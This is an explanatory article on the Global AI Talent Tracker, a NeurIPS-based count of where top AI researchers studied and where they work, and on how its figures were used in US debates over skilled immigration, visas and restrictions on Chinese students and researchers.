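# MacroPolo's AI Talent Tracker in US debates over immigration and AI competition with China

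## What does the AI Talent Tracker count, and what has it found?

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a study of where leading AI researchers earned their first degrees and where they now work. MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a third edition in September 2026. Every edition samples researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference. The figures became standard evidence in US debates over skilled immigration, Chinese students and researchers, and the AI race with China.

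### Who made it

Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury Secretary, founded the Paulson Institute in 2011. The institute describes itself as non-partisan, and its launch release for the tracker, *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), gives its purpose as "fostering a US-China relationship that serves to maintain global order". MacroPolo was its in-house research arm and specialised in interactive charts and databases about China's economy, technology and politics. The tracker's counts have to be judged on their method, but an institute with that purpose has an interest in Chinese researchers continuing to come to the United States, and MacroPolo's staff were open about the policy they favoured. In the launch release, Matt Sheehan, who wrote the first edition with Ishan Banerjee, warned that the American advantage would disappear if the country began closing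 its doors to foreign researchers, including Chinese ones.

In April 2019, about a year before the tracker, MacroPolo researcher Joy Dantong Ma published a small study based on the same idea, MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019). NeurIPS had received more than 4,800 papers for its 2018 meeting, accepted 1,011 and chosen 30 of those for oral presentation. Ma looked up the 113 people who wrote those 30 papers. Sixty-eight of them, or 60%, worked at American institutions, four times as many as in second-placed Canada, but only 29% of the 113 had been undergraduates in the United States. Ten of the 113 were Chinese; nine of them were already in the United States and the tenth was about to start graduate school there. Ten people is a very small sample, but the study already had the design of the later tracker, including the distinction between AI researchers who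 work in America and those who are American.

The following month, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) extended the count to the 3,824 people who wrote the other accepted papers. It estimated that about a quarter of them were Chinese-born, and that 59% of that group were at US institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The estimate was based on a random sample of 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames. MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* covered ten years of the conference and reported that the number of China-educated authors had grown from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. It estimated that roughly three-quarters of all the China-educated authors from that period were working outside China.

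MacroPolo ran for eight years. According to its farewell notice, the Paulson Institute would now focus its independent research on supporting its own programmes, and the website would stay up as an archive. By 2026, the archive's address carried rewritten articles with different figures. The tracker moved to the Carnegie Endowment through Damien Ma, one of its makers and MacroPolo's former managing director. By October 2026 he was director of Carnegie China, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the page for a talk he gave to the National Committee on United States-China Relations. He and Binyi Yang published the 2025 data as Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* and presented it as version 3.0 of the same project.

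### How the count works

For the first edition, Sheehan and Banerjee randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019. These papers had 675 authors. Sheehan and Banerjee searched LinkedIn, personal websites and university pages for each author's undergraduate university, graduate school and current place of work or study, and the country of each. They also noted where the current institution has its headquarters. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a later Carnegie commentary that revisited the same dataset, gives the fullest account of these steps.

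In the tracker, "country of origin" means the country where a researcher earned their undergraduate degree. Someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Boston therefore counts as American. A Tsinghua graduate who has since become a US citizen counts as Chinese and, if working in California, as a foreign national working abroad. This is a reasonable proxy because most people go to university in the country where they grew up, but the tracker has no data on citizenship or visas.

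According to the notes in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the essay that accompanied the tracker's first edition, the researchers who work at American institutions include current graduate students, so a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts toward the American total. The same notes show that some charts assign researchers to the country where their institution has its headquarters, and others to the country where they are physically located. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing is the standard example. The headquarters rule, which MacroPolo had already used in 2019, assigns a Chinese graduate who works there to the United States.

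MacroPolo classes everyone with an accepted paper as "top-tier", roughly the top 20% of the field, and a narrower group as the "most elite", roughly the top 2%. The 20% follows the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. Damien Ma explained in *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that the 2% are the authors whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation. Both percentages thus describe how reviewers judged papers, and they are only a loose guide to where a person ranks among everyone working in AI. In Carnegie's edition, Ma and Yang use "elite" for the whole group that MacroPolo called top-tier.

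The samples differ greatly in size. The 2019 sample has 675 people. For 2022, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the conference accepted 2,671 papers but doesn't give the number of authors sampled, and Ma and Yang describe the earlier sample only as random and much smaller than theirs. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a breakdown of the 2022 data, gives one hint of the sample's size, cautioning that the whole Middle East accounts for fewer than 35 people. By 2025 the conference had grown to 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors, and Carnegie covered about 40% of those authors. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article Damien Ma wrote for the Washington Post, gives the exact figure as 10,280.

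Carnegie could study a sample that large because its researchers no longer had to look people up one at a time. They took career histories from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own education and jobs. AI coding tools helped process the records and people checked the results, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web.

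### The figures

Three different percentages come out of these data, and they are easy to confuse. The workplace share is the percentage of all sampled researchers who work in a given country. The retention rate takes only the researchers who originated in a country and gives the percentage who work there. A stay rate starts from foreigners who are already in the United States and asks how many remain. In the 2019 data China's retention rate was 34%, which looks like a severe brain drain, while 88% of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States had stayed to work there. (Sheehan and Zhuang later traced 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who had been at US institutions, and found 87 still at one in 2025.)

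The table sets the editions side by side. Where Carnegie has restated a 2022 figure, its version stands in brackets.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | MacroPolo | MacroPolo | Carnegie China |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Researchers sampled | 675 | not given | 10,280 |
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% (46%) | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% (46%) | 34% |
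| Working in China | 11% | 28% (27%) | 41% |
| China's retention rate | 34% | 57% (Carnegie's figure) | 69% |

A random sample of 675 people has a margin of error of almost four percentage points on a share near 60%. The margin is probably somewhat larger here because co-authors often work in the same country. The changes in the table are several times larger. In six years, the share of sampled authors who came from China rose from under a third to well over half, and the share working there rose from about one in nine to two in five. Over the same period, the share with American first degrees fell from 20% to 13%.

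Sheehan and Zhuang give MacroPolo's 2022 workplace shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, but Carnegie gives 46% and 27% for the same year. Rounding cannot explain the four-point gap in the US figures, since The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's unrounded numbers as 46.4% and 27.1%. A switch between headquarters and physical location might explain it, as might a fresh cleaning of the old data. But Ma and Yang write that they kept to the earlier methodology, and they give no reason for the change next to the figures. The American share fell by twelve points between 2022 and 2025 if measured from Carnegie's 46%, but only eight if measured from MacroPolo's 42%. China's gain is about the same either way. Comparing 2025 with Carnegie's own 2022 figures is safer, because at least the same team produced both.

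A similar but smaller discrepancy had appeared earlier. In 2020 MacroPolo put the share of researchers working outside their country of origin at 53%. The 2023 edition gave 42% for 2022 and described this as a 13-point fall, which implies a starting figure of 55%.

That fall in mobility was one of the main findings of the 2023 edition, and it extended beyond China. Nearly all Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India. MacroPolo found that the United States was still the top destination, by a wide margin for the most elite group. In 2022, researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of top-tier researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the Chinese share as 38%, which leaves about 37% for the Americans. Graduates of Chinese universities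 were therefore at least as numerous at these institutions as graduates of American ones.

The 2025 edition ranks Peking University first among institutions, a position Google held in 2022. KAIST, South Korea's science and technology institute, climbed twelve places to third, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, a higher share than China does, and Europe keeps 60%.

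### Two headlines from one study

Carnegie published its edition on 23 September 2026, and within weeks news outlets had summarized it in opposite ways, both fair to the data. The Information's headline was that China led the United States. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Straits Times, opened with the figure of 30 Chinese researchers in the United States for every one who had made the opposite journey.

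The case that "China leads" rests on where researchers work, with 41% in China against 34% in the United States, and on the rise in China's retention rate from 57% to 69%. Other figures support the view that "America is still a magnet". The Carnegie Endowment counts a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The United States also keeps 89% of its own graduates, and Chinese graduates' share of the researchers working there rose by a further four points after 2022.

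The net figures appear to be the number of sampled people who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. The published percentages are consistent with this. Of 10,280 people, 34.2% is about 3,520 working in the United States, and 13% is about 1,340 who studied there as undergraduates. The difference is about 2,180, which matches the published 2,145 within rounding. For China, about 4,170 work in the country and about 5,860 took first degrees there, a shortfall of about 1,690. The balances therefore reflect every move these people have made since college. A reader could easily take Carnegie's wording, that the United States "saw a net gain" in 2025, to mean that 2,145 people arrived that year.

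If 69% of those 5,860 graduates work in China, they make up nearly all of the Chinese total, and fewer than 200 people in the sample can have come to China after a first degree elsewhere. In the American total, about 2,300 of 3,520 people have a foreign first degree, roughly the same two-thirds that MacroPolo reported in 2020. China has the larger workforce because it educates so many of these researchers and keeps more of them than it used to, but it still attracts few graduates from other countries.

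Education and retention each account for about half of China's rise. On Carnegie's figures, 46% of the 2022 sample came from China and 57% of those stayed, so researchers who stayed in China made up 26% of the whole sample. In 2025, 57% came from China and 69% of those stayed, which raised the figure to 39%. Had the retention rate stayed at 57%, the larger supply of Chinese graduates would have raised it only to about 32%. This matters for the policy argument because American visa rules can affect whether Chinese graduates leave home but can do very little about how many China trains. Ma and Yang attribute the higher retention to two likely causes, more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa restrictions, but their data cannot separate the two.

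The 30-to-1 ratio compares researchers of Chinese origin in the United States with researchers of American origin in China. It was 46 to 1 in 2022. The sample contains more than four times as many Chinese graduates as American ones, so the ratio would be above 4 to 1 even if both groups were equally willing to move, though 30 to 1 is still much higher than that.

The number of authors working in the United States may have grown even as their share fell from 46% to 34%. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the total number of authors grew at least as fast, the American group grew by roughly 60% and the Chinese group more than tripled.

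### From student visa to green card

MacroPolo found in 2020 that most of the foreign-educated researchers at American institutions first came for graduate school. They usually enter on an F-1 student visa. After the degree, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets them work for one to three years. To stay longer, they generally need an employer to petition for an H-1B, the visa for skilled workers. The law caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, though universities are exempt. In September 2026, Stan reported that the Trump administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas. The last step is a green card, which gives permanent residence and which an employer usually sponsors. The law limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country, so applicants from China and India can wait for years.

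## How was the tracker used to argue for more skilled immigration?

Advocates of skilled immigration used the tracker to argue that visa limits would weaken the United States in AI, because the country employs many more top AI researchers than it educates and foreigners fill the gap. MacroPolo had made this case before the tracker existed. In its 2019 study of 113 conference authors, it advised America to "double down on what it's best at: importing foreign talent". It also complained that the Trump administration was making work visas harder to get while issuing an executive order on AI leadership. Think tanks and a national commission later asked for specific changes to visas and green cards, some citing the tracker and others reaching the same conclusion from different evidence.

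### The imported-talent argument

The tracker is good evidence that the gap exists and that foreigners fill it. In 2025, 34% of the sampled researchers worked in the United States, but only 13% had earned their undergraduate degrees there. Most of the foreigners came for graduate school, so American universities trained them too.

The tracker has no data on visas, so it cannot show how visa rules affect the number of researchers. In 2020 MacroPolo tried to make up for this by estimating what would happen if the government cancelled the visas of all international students and they all went home. The United States would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of its whole top-tier pool, which means that students made up a little under a third of that pool. The estimate shows how many researchers depend on student visas, but not how many would leave under a milder measure,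 such as the suspension of OPT that Washington was then considering, or how many Americans would take the vacant places.

Studies of who stays after graduating give better evidence. In 2019 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that about 90% of international AI PhD students took a job in the United States after finishing their degree and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Stay rates were above 90% for students from India and China and about 75% for Europeans. This counts against the argument that long waits for green cards drive graduates away, because Indians and Chinese face the longest waits and were still among the most likely to stay.

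Other research does find that waiting drives people away. Jeremy Neufeld (2026), director of immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that each extra year of waiting for a green card lowers the retention rate of new PhDs by more than five percentage points. That estimate covers immigrants with doctorates in all fields and is hard to reconcile with CSET's figures for AI. Visa rules may have more influence on where researchers work than on whether they stay. Startups, unlike universities, are subject to the H-1B cap, and according to Neufeld only 7% of foreign-born PhDs have research and development jobs at startups, compared with 16% of American-born PhDs.

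The tracker also doesn't measure how much a country's AI industry gains from its researchers. Advocates usually cite data on company founders for this. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Jakub Kraus, 2025), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, reports that 60% of the American companies on a Forbes list of promising AI startups had at least one immigrant co-founder, although immigrants are only about 14% of the population. The comparison overstates the difference, because a company with several founders has several chances to include an immigrant. If every company had three founders and 14% of all founders were immigrants, about 36% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder, which is still well below 60%.

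### Two articles from 2025

In April 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, based a visa proposal on the tracker. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* cites figures from the 2023 edition throughout. According to the tracker, the share of top-tier researchers working in the United States had fallen from 59% to 42% in three years, and the share of the most elite from 65% to 57%. ITIF asked for either a special H-1B category or a green-card route for foreign AI researchers with at least a master's degree. It also wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to give leading university researchers five-year grants, partly because some prominent AI academics had left for industry. In December, ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025) used NSF degree data to argue for faster green cards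 for foreigners with advanced American degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

ITIF reads the falling shares of researchers working in the United States as a sign that the country has become less attractive to them. The data don't establish that, because a share can fall while the number of researchers grows. If the number of authors per NeurIPS paper held steady between 2019 and 2022, the number working in the United States rose by about a third.

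The article also warns of growing dependence on Chinese researchers, who went from 27% to 38% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions. But the American share also rose, from 31% to 37%, so the share from all other countries must have dropped from 42% to 25%. The foreign share as a whole fell from 69% to 63%. These figures might be as much a reason to recruit harder in India and Europe as to welcome more Chinese researchers.

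Kraus writes that about 72% of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from outside the United States, citing only "estimates". The figure very probably comes from the tracker. According to ITIF, the American share of the most elite researchers fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, which leaves 72% for all other countries. Kraus also writes that about a third of elite researchers come from India and China. This is consistent with the most elite group, in which China's share was 26%, but not with the top-tier group, in which China alone had 47%.

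The 72% describes elite researchers worldwide, including many who have never worked in the United States. With 4% of the world's population, the country does well to educate 28% of the most elite researchers. Judging American dependence on immigrants requires the foreign share of researchers who work in the country, and the figures ITIF quotes set a minimum for it. If 57% of the most elite work in the United States and only 28% were undergraduates there, at least half of those working there came from abroad, even if no American left.

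Kraus concludes that the administration should make AI talent an explicit priority and streamline existing immigration routes for researchers. He doesn't propose a new visa.

### Commissions and Congress

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its final report, in March 2021, proposed a national technology strategy with four pillars, the first of which was "winning the AI talent competition", according to CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness*. The report's tenth chapter, *The Talent Competition*, recommended a green card for every foreigner who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, has a job offer in a STEM field and poses no security risk. These green cards would not count against the annual caps. The commission also wanted to raise the number of employment-based green cards from 140,000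 to 280,000 a year. It proposed loosening the criteria for the O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual cap, so that engineers who have built important technology without publishing papers could qualify.

The endnotes to these recommendations don't cite MacroPolo, but the commission did cite the tracker in drafting the chapter. It used the tracker for the estimate that Chinese researchers made up roughly 29% of the world's top-tier deep learning talent, and for the point that the United States ranks well on talent because it attracts people from abroad. The tracker helped the commission describe the problem, but the remedies were older. As *The Talent Competition* points out, the Senate passed a bill in 2013 that would have exempted STEM graduates with American master's degrees or doctorates from the green-card caps.

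Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the tracker's first edition, welcomed the commission's report the same month in MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021). His commentary doesn't mention the tracker. He called talent the most important aspect of AI leadership and argued that the United States could not wait decades for its own schools to produce an AI workforce. He also expected immigration to be politically very difficult. He thought the best hope was an unspoken agreement between the parties to keep skilled technology workers out of the wider fight over immigration, but admitted this was a long shot.

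In May 2023 about 70 former officials and executives made a similar appeal to the House committee on competition with China. They asked for a hearing on the shortage of STEM talent and spoke favourably of exempting people with advanced STEM degrees from the green-card caps. Their footnotes cite the commission but not MacroPolo, so they did not use the tracker to make their case.

*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), a submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan, uses evidence about startup founders and doctoral degrees to argue for more skilled immigration. It also cites a CSET survey in which a third of the AI PhDs who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Only Congress can raise the immigration caps, so the paper lists steps the executive branch could take alone. It could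 add AI occupations to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations for which employers face less paperwork when they sponsor a green card. It could try to recover more than 300,000 green cards that earlier administrations never issued. The Defense Department could also use all 100 of the H-1B visas it is allotted for research projects, since it uses only about 30% of them.

Neufeld's testimony of March 2026 makes the same case, chiefly from data on startups, innovation and visas. He credits immigrants with 32% of American innovation since 1976 and 40% of the country's Nobel Prizes in science. He also reports that 54% of international students go on to OPT after graduating, and about one in four graduates eventually gets an H-1B. In 2025 employers registered more than 358,000 candidates for 85,000 capped visas. These data can show where people drop out of the visa system, which the tracker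 cannot. But they cover graduates of every field, and the best AI researchers may well fare better than average.

### American workers and American students

Many opponents of larger visa programmes want to protect American jobs and wages, and advocates concede part of their case. Neufeld accepts that the H-1B lottery has suited outsourcing companies, which want as many visas as possible and care less about which workers receive them. *The Talent Competition* notes that underpaid workers waiting for a green card can't easily quit or bargain, because they risk losing their employer's sponsorship. Their employers therefore have less reason to raise anyone's pay. Critics also point to fraud. Mark Krikorian's testimony to a House task force, *Hearing on 'Abuses of U.S. Immigration Policies and Resulting Impacts on Americans'* (2026), mentions OPT worksites with no workers and "industrialized"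 H-1B fraud.

ITIF calls the worry about jobs unfounded, citing a forecast by the consultancy Bain that demand for AI workers will reach 1.3 million over two years while supply reaches only 645,000. But 1.3 million is about fifty times the number of people worldwide who wrote papers for NeurIPS in 2025. The article's evidence that foreigners are indispensable comes from a small group of researchers, not the much larger workforce it uses to argue that they displace nobody.

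Oschinski and colleagues have more relevant evidence of a shortage. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of computer research scientists employed in the United States grew by 73%, and their average wages rose by 27%, four times as fast as the national average. Together, fast hiring and fast-rising pay suggest that demand outran supply. American researchers could lose that wage growth if supply catches up. Kraus admits that policymakers face a trade-off between leading in AI and raising the share of AI jobs that native-born Americans hold. The Hoover Institution has promoted a compromise in which Congress would enforce requirements to recruit Americans first and open targeted immigration routes for experts in critical technologies. The tracker has no data on pay or vacancies, so neither side can use it to support its case on this question.

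Another reply is that the country should train more Americans, which the commission also wanted. *The Talent Competition* proposes 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. It sets the graduate stipend at $70,000 a year to persuade Americans to do research instead of going straight into private-sector jobs. If a higher stipend would work, then so few Americans do AI doctorates partly because they have better-paid alternatives. A student who enters college on one of these scholarships would still be most of a decade away from finishing a doctorate. The tracker can't show whether foreign students are taking graduate places that Americans want, because it has no data on rejected applicants.

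The strongest objection to using the tracker as evidence for a bigger H-1B programme is that it covers too few people. On Carnegie's percentages, about 8,800 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors worked in the United States, and about 5,700 of those had a foreign first degree. They arrived over many years, but they equal only about one-fifteenth of the new H-1Bs that the cap allows in a single year. Many of them don't need an H-1B, because they are still students or already have a green card. Including other conferences would raise the number, but the H-1B covers specialised jobs of every kind, so figures about a few thousand elite researchers can't justify or discredit the whole programme.

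The tracker's figures are better evidence for narrow measures, such as loosening the criteria for the O-1 visa, which would help the kind of people who publish at NeurIPS. There were about 15,000 to 18,000 new O-1 visas a year when the commission reported. Neufeld proposes an even narrower measure, a federal Office of Talent Assessment that would identify the world's top scientists in fields critical to defence and have 80 green cards a year to offer them.

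### What the government did

Policymakers in Washington acted on little of this. Congress set the caps on skilled immigration in 1990, and Neufeld told Congress in 2026 that they had barely changed. When Donald Trump returned to office, Axios' *High-skilled immigration takes back seat in new Washington* (2025) reported that Congress and the administration would not seriously consider easier routes for skilled immigrants for months. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had already said that nobody on his team would work on immigration policy. According to Kraus, someone at a White House event in July 2025 asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent, and Kratsios talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centres.

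In September 2025 the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers. As Neufeld described it the following March, the fee applies to people who enter from abroad, but not to those who switch from a student visa inside the country. It therefore does not affect most of the researchers in the tracker's figures, who came as graduate students. Universities, research hospitals and national laboratories must pay it when they hire directly from overseas. Between 2017 and 2022, employers exempt from the H-1B cap recruited 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians from overseas, and Neufeld thinks the fee would probably have blocked them.

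Since 2026, the H-1B lottery has given better odds to people whose pay is high for their occupation, which in practice favours senior workers over recent graduates. Neufeld calculates that a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 now has better odds than a young paediatric surgeon earning $260,000. Kraus makes the same point by comparing an event planner with an early-career AI engineer. In Neufeld's simulations, awarding the visas by pay alone would raise the programme's economic value by 88% over ten years without adding more visas.

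The administration has also proposed to limit international students to four years before they must seek an extension, which is less time than most doctorates take. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to complete a PhD and stay in the United States. Among them, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen to study there under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. The Gold Card, which offers faster green card approval for $1 million, does little for Indian and Chinese researchers because per-country limits on green cards still apply to them.

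New international enrolment at American universities fell by 17% in the autumn of 2025, according to Neufeld. Doctoral students usually need a year or more to publish, so Carnegie's 2025 data are too early to show any effect on the number of researchers.

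## How did it enter the dispute over Chinese students and researchers?

On 29 May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. The Paulson Institute launched the tracker eleven days later, and Mozur and Metz's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.: Chinese Talent* (2020) reported its findings in the New York Times the same day. The article presented Chinese researchers as a source of American strength at a time when the government was treating some of them as a threat. Matt Sheehan, the tracker's co-author, repeated to the newspaper his warning against broad restrictions and said that China would gladly take back anyone the United States turned away.

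The article opened with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. At least five of the dozen or so Google researchers who worked on it in 2018 were Chinese nationals. The Pentagon accepted this because the work involved no classified data. The example could reassure readers worried about talent, but it could just as easily alarm those worried about espionage. The American Security Council Foundation, which publishes on national security, reposted the whole article the next day and filed it under "Emerging Threats", among other categories. The article also reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had seen a significant drop in applications from Chinese researchers, an early sign of the effect Sheehan feared.

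### Whom the order covers

The order, the White House's *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020), applies to Chinese citizens who seek an F student visa or a J exchange visa for graduate study or research. It bars those who have ever studied at, worked for or done research for a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, which the order defines as acquiring foreign technologies and diverting them to military use. It also bars those whom such an organisation funds. Undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields of no use to the strategy are exempt. The order has no end date, and it required the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of students already in the country.

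The order lists no universities or fields. In early 2021 CSET estimated that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes in the United States. CSET had low confidence in this estimate, which assumed that the order covered all STEM subjects and a small group of universities, chiefly eleven that were already under strict American export controls. A broader reading would exclude far more people. Burke (2021) pointed out in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* that almost all, if not all, major Chinese universities have some part in military-civil fusion, so officials could refuse a doctoral student because of where she took her bachelor's degree. The tracker's headline figures cannot show how many leading AI researchers the order would have kept out, because they do not distinguish between Chinese universities.

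By 8 September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. A spokeswoman described the people affected as "a small subset" of the Chinese who come to study and do research, according to a report carried by The Express Tribune. In fiscal year 2021, consular officers refused another 1,964 visas under the order. VOA's *US Does Not Unfairly Target Chinese Students Entering the Country*, a fact-check by the US government's international broadcaster, puts this at about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students that year. But the visas issued include those for undergraduates, whom the order exempts. The 1,964 refusals equal about a tenth of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start STEM graduate programmes in a normal year.

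Even that comparison is rough, since some of the people refused were visiting researchers or students halfway through a degree. The PIE News (2023), which covers international education, described a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transportation who visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return. Counts of refusals also exclude people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

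President Biden kept the order. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), a notice updated in August 2024, reported that the order had kept a few of the university's graduate students from getting visas, though many others had succeeded. The order was still in force in June 2025, according to *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?* (Guerra, 2025), an article by an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

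### The case for restriction

The proclamation's central claim is that China uses some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". It expresses particular concern about people with past ties to the Chinese military, because the Chinese authorities could exploit or co-opt them. The White House fact sheet on the order said that China should not be able to advance its military through access to American universities, and promised that legitimate students would not be affected. In June 2025, Trump issued another proclamation, which accused China of using visiting students to collect information at elite universities.

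The claim has a basis in real cases, though neither of the two described here concerned AI. VOA cites Ji Chaoqun, who came to the United States on a student visa to study electrical engineering and was sentenced to eight years in prison in January 2023. Prosecutors said he was an agent of China's Ministry of State Security who gathered personal data on Chinese-American scientists and engineers for possible recruitment. Zheng Zaosong, a visiting scholar, tried to smuggle 21 vials of biological research material out of the country.

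Some of the worry is that the United States helps a rival build its AI industry, without any spying or lawbreaking, when Chinese researchers train at American universities and then go home. People in the industry told Mozur and Metz that AI differs from other sensitive fields because researchers generally publish what they find. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said that the key ingredient in basic AI research was people, not algorithms. These points are a good answer to the fear of theft, at least for work that ends up in conference papers. But Clark's point adds to the worry about training, because researchers who go home take their expertise with them.

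Both White House texts predate the tracker, and VOA's defence of the order doesn't mention it. Advocates of restriction could also use its figures. ITIF presented the rising Chinese share of researchers at American institutions as growing dependence, but someone else could just as fairly call it growing exposure. Choosing between those descriptions requires knowing how many Chinese researchers eventually leave and how often they pass on sensitive work. The tracker has no data on how often they pass on such work.

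### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage for China. No official list of its cases exists, so the counts come from outsiders. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, uses MIT Technology Review's count of at least 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage or intellectual property theft, and many of the research integrity cases ended in dismissal or acquittal.

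Guerra adds that courts convicted only 25% of the people charged, compared with the department's usual 91%. The comparison is a little unfair because some defendants were out of reach. Ye Yanqing, whom prosecutors accused in 2020 of visa fraud and acting as a foreign agent, was in China and stayed there. But absent defendants don't explain the dismissals and acquittals.

The department dropped the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged concerns that it had contributed to a "harmful perception" of bias. By then the programme had done some damage. In a 2021 survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them.

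### The case against

In 2024, Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* cited the tracker's 2022 finding that 47% of top-tier researchers came from China, along with a rise from 11% to 28% in the share working there. It blamed that rise partly on American hostility to Chinese scientists. Brookings conceded that a small number of Chinese students had taken part in espionage but argued that suspicion of the whole group had turned into racism. It also thought the tracker undercounts Chinese talent because it misses people such as Ricky Wang, who helped build OpenAI's video generator Sora. Wang grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley.

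Part of that rise came from the larger supply of Chinese graduates. If China's retention rate had stayed at its 2019 level of 34%, the larger supply would have raised the share to about 16%. Most of the increase therefore came from more people staying, as Brookings says, but the figures are not evidence for its explanation of why they stayed.

Brookings accepts that the United States should depend less on a single country but sees few alternatives, since India produced only 5% of top-tier researchers. The tracker is good evidence for that point.

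Burke, writing for Carnegie, accepted that China had used researchers with military ties for espionage inside the United States. He objected mainly to refusing people because of their university without assessing them individually, which he thought too sweeping. He also pointed to a less visible restriction in American export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as exporting it. In April 2020 the Commerce Department ended an exemption that had let companies do this without licences for many Chinese staff. Licences could take six to eight months. Most university research is exempt, so the burden fell on companies, especially in semiconductors. Burke warned that American firms that cannot hire the people they need at home tend to move research abroad, often to China itself.

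The Quincy Institute proposes "smart openness", under which education and basic research would stay open by default, while the government would screen particular projects in sensitive areas such as military AI and advanced chips. This would address the theft of specific technologies much better than a list of suspect universities does. It does little to address the fear that American universities are training a rival's workforce, since a student can learn to do excellent AI research without working on a sensitive project. Quincy responds that most of the students stay in the United States.

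### Do Chinese researchers stay?

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's December 2025 follow-up of the tracker's 2019 sample. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. Among the 87 still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at seven large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. Forty were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or postdoctoral posts.

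A loss of 13 people out of 100 in six years is about 2% a year, over a period that included a pandemic, the last years of the China Initiative and a boom in Chinese AI. With a sample this small, the true share could be several points higher or lower, but a mass exodus would have shown up. The result applies to people who had already published at a top conference and, in many cases, settled into careers. Students who arrived later, under tighter rules, may behave differently.

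The ten who went to China also matter out of proportion to their number. Two founded startups, two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before starting Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models. An advocate of restriction could reasonably argue that Yang alone matters more than many of the 87. But nobody could have identified him in advance, and a rule strict enough to exclude him would have excluded most of the others too.

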